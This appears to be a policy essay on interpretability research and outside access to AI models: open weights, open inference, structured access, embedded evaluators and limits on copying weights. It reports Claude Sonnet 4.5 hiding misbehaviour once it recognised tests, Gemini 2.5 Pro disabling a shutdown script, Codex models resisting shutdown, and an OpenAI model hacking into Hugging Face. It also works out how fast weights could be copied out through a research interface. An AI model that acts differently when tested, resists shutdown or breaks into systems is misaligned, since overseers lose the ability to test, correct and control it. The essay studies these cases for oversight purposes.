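Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year before Anthropic. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now start from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

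Their main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that the change might have caused some of the misbehaviour, though they doubt it. The researchers had needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction. Sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break activations into separate features, did no better, despite the enormous effort the field had put into them. DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and regretted not testing sooner whether they helped with real tasks.

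Bau had commented on a draft, and organisers of a workshop that December asked for his opinion of the programme. His reply, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), tells a story about glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, a practical invention that Bau values highly. A Dutch spectacle-maker then combined lenses into a spyglass, which Galileo improved and used to show Venetian senators ships fifty miles away. He next pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and found moons around Jupiter.

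Bau sorts interpretability research by purpose. One kind, the closest to Nanda's programme, aims to catch models that conceal information. A second helps people learn from AI so that they keep thinking for themselves, and Bau considers it the most important and most neglected. The essay defends a third kind, basic science. Until now, human minds were the only clear example of rational thought. AI is a second example that researchers can take apart, and Bau thinks they should use it to study what thinking, belief and meaning are.

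He described an example of such work to Mounk in 2026. Researchers had a model translate the Spanish word "gato" (cat) into Portuguese, where the word is the same, so the model could have simply copied it. They applied the model's final step, which turns activations into words, to its middle layers and got "cat" and "feline" in English, and sometimes the Chinese word for cat. The model seemed to represent the concept independently of any particular language while translating. Bau's spring 2026 course at Northeastern University paired doctoral students from other fields with computer scientists to look for concepts from the students' fields inside language models.

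The story of Galileo is of limited help in deciding how researchers should spend their time, because it describes a success. Many other people have followed their curiosity and found nothing. Nanda and colleagues agree that undirected work might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it. They think too many people already do, because researchers enjoy it, and suggest checking after about two weeks whether an exploration has led to anything testable. Bau agreed with a reader who objected that Galileo had been working on a serious question of his day, and he revised the essay. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the field should do undirected work, and Nanda's team admits that it is hard to tell how much of it already does.

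Bau had made a related argument about engineering in September 2025, in Mounk's interview *David Bau on How Artificial Intelligence Works*. For decades, he said, mainstream AI scientists preferred methods whose internal numbers they could explain. Then neural networks worked so well that researchers grew comfortable with not understanding them, and they now teach students that looking inside is not part of the job. Bau called this "a fundamental error", because engineers are responsible for knowing that their systems do what they should.

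The essay and the free parts of the two interviews make the case for understanding models, not for rules about access. A company could accept all of it while keeping its models closed and doing the research itself. Nanda and colleagues provide more direct evidence, both for and against the need for access. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, they found the cause by reading its reasoning and changing the prompt. The prompt had not made clear which instruction took priority, and once it did, the model always complied. They no longer believe that methods using internals are inherently more rigorous. But another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted shutdown occasionally, and DeepMind's team could not investigate properly because the models were closed.

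They also say Lindsey's group at Anthropic has succeeded partly because it is among the first to see inside each new frontier model, where much remains to be discovered. Outsiders don't get this early access. If the company teams now concentrate on results within a year or two, universities will have to do more of the basic research, and their lack of access will matter more.

### Asking for the training data as well

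Some scientists want more openness than Bau does. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) asked which conclusions a study can support at each degree of openness. They found that the developer of a closed model may change or withdraw it, so nobody can repeat the experiment. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, their scores on one test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%, and neither of the GPT-3.5 versions in that comparison is still available. The service may also add hidden instructions, filters or web search, so a researcher can't tell whether an answer reflects the model or these additions.

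The third problem is that text alone leaves out too much. To test whether a model understands the physical world, a researcher might compare the probabilities it assigns to "leaves" and "water" as the word for what a camper stuffs into a sweater to make a pillow. A chat window shows only the word the model picks.

The table applies this reasoning to Bau's standard as well, which Michaelov and colleagues did not assess.

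| What the scientist wants to do | Closed model | Open inference | Open weights | Weights, data and training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat an experiment years later | If the developer keeps that version | If the host keeps that version | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Change activations and measure the effect | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
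| Trace a behaviour to the training data | No | No | Rarely | Often |

The second row shows a weakness in Bau's proposal that is unrelated to security. A host that can withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw one that scientists are studying, either by choice or because a government forces it to. James Landay, Stanford HAI's director, cited a 2026 US export-control order that forced Anthropic to take two of its latest models offline. A promise to keep old versions for research would help, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed provider that made one.

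Landay and Ai2 are concerned with the last row. To Landay, publishing weights without the data is only "open distribution", because outsiders still can't see what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does. Stanford HAI wants developers to release the code, the tools, and either the data or a full account of it that others can audit. Bau's standard explicitly leaves the training details private. Under it, a researcher could find out that the loan model uses gender, but not which training documents caused it to do so.

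In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), Ai2 lists studies that used its Olmo models and says a fully open model was essential to all of them. One study, by Arb Research and several universities, did need this openness because it searched Olmo 3's training data. It found that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Ai2 also lists work at Northeastern on demographic bias in medicine, which appears to include the study Bau co-authored. But the experiments in that study changed activations and prompts, which any model with open weights would have allowed.

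Bau asks for less because he wants access to models whose owners will never publish them. Ai2 can open everything about Olmo because it built Olmo for that purpose, and scientists can use it to learn how training shapes a model. They can't use it to check what a bank's closed model did with a particular application, because that model has different weights and training data. A company might agree to open inference for such a model while refusing to release its data, but by the end of 2026 no leading developer had adopted Bau's standard for its closed models.

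## Objections from critics of open weights, and how far remote access answers them

Critics of open weights do not appear to have responded to Bau by name. They argue generally against releasing the weights of powerful models, which he doesn't propose, so much of their case supports his. Their arguments can also be used to judge remote access, which has to let scientists study a model's internals without the dangers of releasing its weights.

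### The case against release

In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, denied this in a statement Anthropic published. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that powerful ones may be riskier than closed models because nobody can withdraw the weights after release, and developers can do little to monitor how people use them. Developers also struggle to make safeguards last, because people with the weights can remove them.

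Amodei's main example of a dangerous skill is biological. He fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model favours the attackers.

He did not ask for a ban, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks that danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights.

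Other safety-minded writers disagree about how urgent the problem is. *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a neutral post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would limit the threat of an open-weight model taking over. That lead is less reassuring in Amodei's example, because he thinks a defence would take years.

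Developers may also find ways to make open-weight models safer before release. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising possibility. A developer could also try leaving dangerous material out of the training data, though a model might still become good at hacking as its general abilities improve.

### What the defenders of open weights reply

More than 200 companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Open weights also let many teams look for faults and develop safeguards. Closed models can suffer break-ins or fail in ways outsiders can't see,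 and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The argument about defence is stronger for software than for biology. A company that finds a flaw in its code can often fix it within days, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Amodei replies that nobody should assume which side benefits, and that tests before release should settle the question. Although such tests can measure a model's abilities, they can't easily show how quickly hospitals or software companies would respond.

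Both sides have money at stake. Two days before the letter's date, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that closed developers stood to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI still signed the letter. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive led the letter, and Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Artzi admits that academics have an interest too, because their research depends on open models.

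Artzi also gives an example that supports Bau's claim about accountability better than the support Bau himself gave. After an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face knew which company to approach and asked for a $100 million settlement. The victim of an attack by a downloaded model might never find out who ran it. But keeping the OpenAI model's weights private had not prevented the attack.

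David Atkinson (2025) raises a legal objection in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*. He argues that developers of open models use words such as "democratization" to seek exemptions from rules, while their models often make unlawful conduct easier and do little to reduce the dominance of large companies.

### Where Bau agrees

Bau accepts the critics' central point that nobody can recall a released model, and he shares their concern about theft of weights. He proposes hosting the model instead and letting outsiders work on it there.

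Remote access answers the critics only when a developer chooses it over releasing the weights. If the developer also publishes the weights, hosting a copy doesn't change the risk. Remote access would make the most difference for the strongest closed models, because scientists would gain access to internals they can't study now, and the public would face less risk than from a release.

Even then, some risk would remain. To find out whether a model can help with an attack, a researcher may need to train it further or switch off its refusals, and a dishonest user would want to do the same. A host can record these experiments and cut the user off, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy, but the host still has to notice the misuse in time.

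### The 2023 proposal for structured access

Bau took the term "structured access" from Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), which uses Toby Shevlane's definition. Under that definition, structured access aims to stop users from doing harm with a system and from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. To find out how much access safety researchers need under such an arrangement, Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and background information such as training data, snapshots from training and families of related models.

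Most tests of what models can do needed only sampling, preferably after fine-tuning. Interpretability research needed much more access, often the ability to both inspect and modify a model. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access to the most capable models.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs", interfaces that give scientists more access than ordinary customers get. The core features were better information about the model, token probabilities, fine-tuning, access to model families, and stable versions, which would help researchers repeat old experiments. They left reading and changing activations off this list, but expected such access to become more important if interpretability matured. They intended the service for sufficiently trusted researchers on sufficiently relevant projects, and each would get the minimum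 access the work required.

Bau's plan would give more users deeper access. He makes access to activations the basis of the standard, and Bau and colleagues wanted "permissionless innovation", with start-ups building businesses inside the system. This would produce more science, but it would also give a thief more opportunities.

### Does remote access preclude copying?

A caption in the 2025 submission describes open inference as a system that "precludes copying". Bau was more careful in a footnote to his 2024 memo, where he proposed contracts that forbid users to extract the weights and a limit on how much data can leave the system. The limit should be so low, relative to the size of the model, that stealing the weights would use up all users' combined allowance for many months or years, and a vigilant host would notice.

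An illustrative sum shows why the word "combined" matters. If an interface let users download whatever numbers they liked, the time needed to copy a model would be

days = size of the model ÷ (number of accounts × daily limit per account).

A model with 405 billion weights at 4 bytes each takes up 1.62 terabytes. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, one account would need 1,620 days, or almost four and a half years, to copy all the weights. Two hundred accounts working together would need about eight days, or about four if each weight took up 2 bytes.

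A limit on each account therefore gives little protection against a group, or against one person with many false identities, so the host has to monitor total downloads. To make copying take a year even if every user took part, it would have to limit the total to about 4.4 gigabytes a day, or 22 megabytes each for 200 users.

Some experiments fit easily within 22 megabytes. The loan experiment needs one probability per application, and the allowance would cover millions of them. Training a probe on downloaded activations takes more data. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 activations per token at each layer, which take up about 33 kilobytes at 2 bytes each. Downloading one layer's activations for one token from each of 2,400 conversations, the number in the Harvard project, would use about 79 megabytes, or more than three days' allowance. But a researcher who trained the probe on the host's computers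 could download just the finished probe, at about 33 kilobytes. Bau intends people to work this way, which makes a strict limit more practical than it first appears.

Theft would be harder to detect with more users. If 1,620 honest users each downloaded 1 gigabyte a day, the daily total would equal the size of the whole model, and a theft could go unnoticed in the ordinary traffic. The host could cut everyone's allowance, check identities more strictly, or inspect what people download. Each measure would make the system safer but less like the open web that Bau and his co-authors took as their example.

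The limit also covers only the research interface, so it wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights or a hacker from breaking into the host's machines. A network of several hosts would give such people more targets. NDIF can't yet show how well the defence works, because the models it offers are already free to download. "Precludes" is therefore too strong a word, though a well-run host could make copying through the interface slow and easy to notice.

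### What can leave without the weights

Distillation trains one model to imitate another from its outputs, so it needs no copy of the weights. A thousand-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so even the strict total of 4.4 gigabytes a day would allow more than 700,000 answers. Amodei says industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. The signatories of the open letter defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, but they agree with him that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with abuse.

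People can already train an imitation of a model on the text it produces through an ordinary chat service. Open inference could make this risk worse, because an imitator may learn more per example from token probabilities and activations than from text alone. A host would have to look for suspicious patterns of questions as well as large downloads.

Researchers with remote access can still take away what they learn about a model, and some of those findings may help companies build more powerful AI. Bau and colleagues came close to promising this when they told the government that developers can't build many ambitious applications because nobody understands the mechanisms inside AI. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could accept that whole argument and see the result as a drawback.

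The same finding might help one person make a model safer and another make it stronger, though there is little evidence on how large that effect would be. Secrecy would not prevent the second use, since companies can apply their own discoveries privately. Publication would let both competitors and independent safety researchers use the finding. Bau's argument for resilience depends on those researchers knowing what they are dealing with, but it offers no way to decide whether a particular finding is too useful to publish.

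### A few outsiders inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the leading companies began to admit outsiders, though on different terms from those Bau proposes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for InternetUA (October 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in set categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

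OpenAI followed in November 2026, announcing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Bau's 2025 co-authors Schwettmann and McGrath had helped found Transluce and Goodfire, respectively.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts, and can use some of their own tools. The published terms include chains of thought, which Bau trusts only a little, but don't mention activations or weights, so Transluce can't count on seeing the internals he wants opened to outsiders.

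The table sets the two arrangements with published terms beside the one that Bau and his co-authors proposed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Open inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves | Researchers and businesses; nobody has settled who would select them |
| What they can study | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's own risk staff can | A few models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts | Activations and gradients, including by intervention, but not training |
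| What they can publish | Their own assessments | Their own report, with no results on internal-only models | Bau and colleagues propose no restriction |
| What the company controls | Removal of information in set categories | Removal of non-public information, and any further access | Under a company host, access to the model |

Assessors embedded in an AI company can see things that would not be visible through open inference. A scientist using NDIF, for example, could study a model's activations in detail without learning that the company had failed to monitor it. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the fault behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff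 will spend four months at OpenAI examining training, evaluations and internal use, and will check whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them.

But other scientists can't easily check what the assessors find. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced in October, which covered only set categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

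When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not give the committee the full report. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with AI responsible for most of the speed-up. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic may have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing methods for speeding up AI development could be dangerous. But members of parliament then have to trust METR's judgement on a question where METR reports considerable uncertainty.

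Critics also question how independent the assessors are. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce can publicly report any refusals, and it will give its uncensored findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

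OpenAI's arrangements also fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says it doesn't have this access, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, complains about the shortfall while praising the choice of assessors. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Stephen Casper, Bau's co-author on audits, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The six-week pilot is far more limited, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader one in early 2027.

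Bau wanted audits to come from "a living ecosystem of scientists and industry participants", and the companies have admitted a few small teams. Some safety researchers want companies to provide more access. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post, urges companies to give outside safety groups access to the same models as their own staff, mainly for use in research. One commenter added that people who study AI need different things, including fine-tuning and interfaces to the internals. The commenter thought companies could manage the added risks of leaks and misuse if far fewer outsiders than employees had access, perhaps a fifth as many.

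The same commenter expected admitting outsiders to become easier. As AI becomes more powerful, companies will want to depend less on the honesty of their own staff, and so will have reason to build interfaces that stay secure even against hostile users. They could then offer those interfaces to outside scientists. Such a company would have most of the technology for Bau's standard, but it would still choose which scientists to let in.
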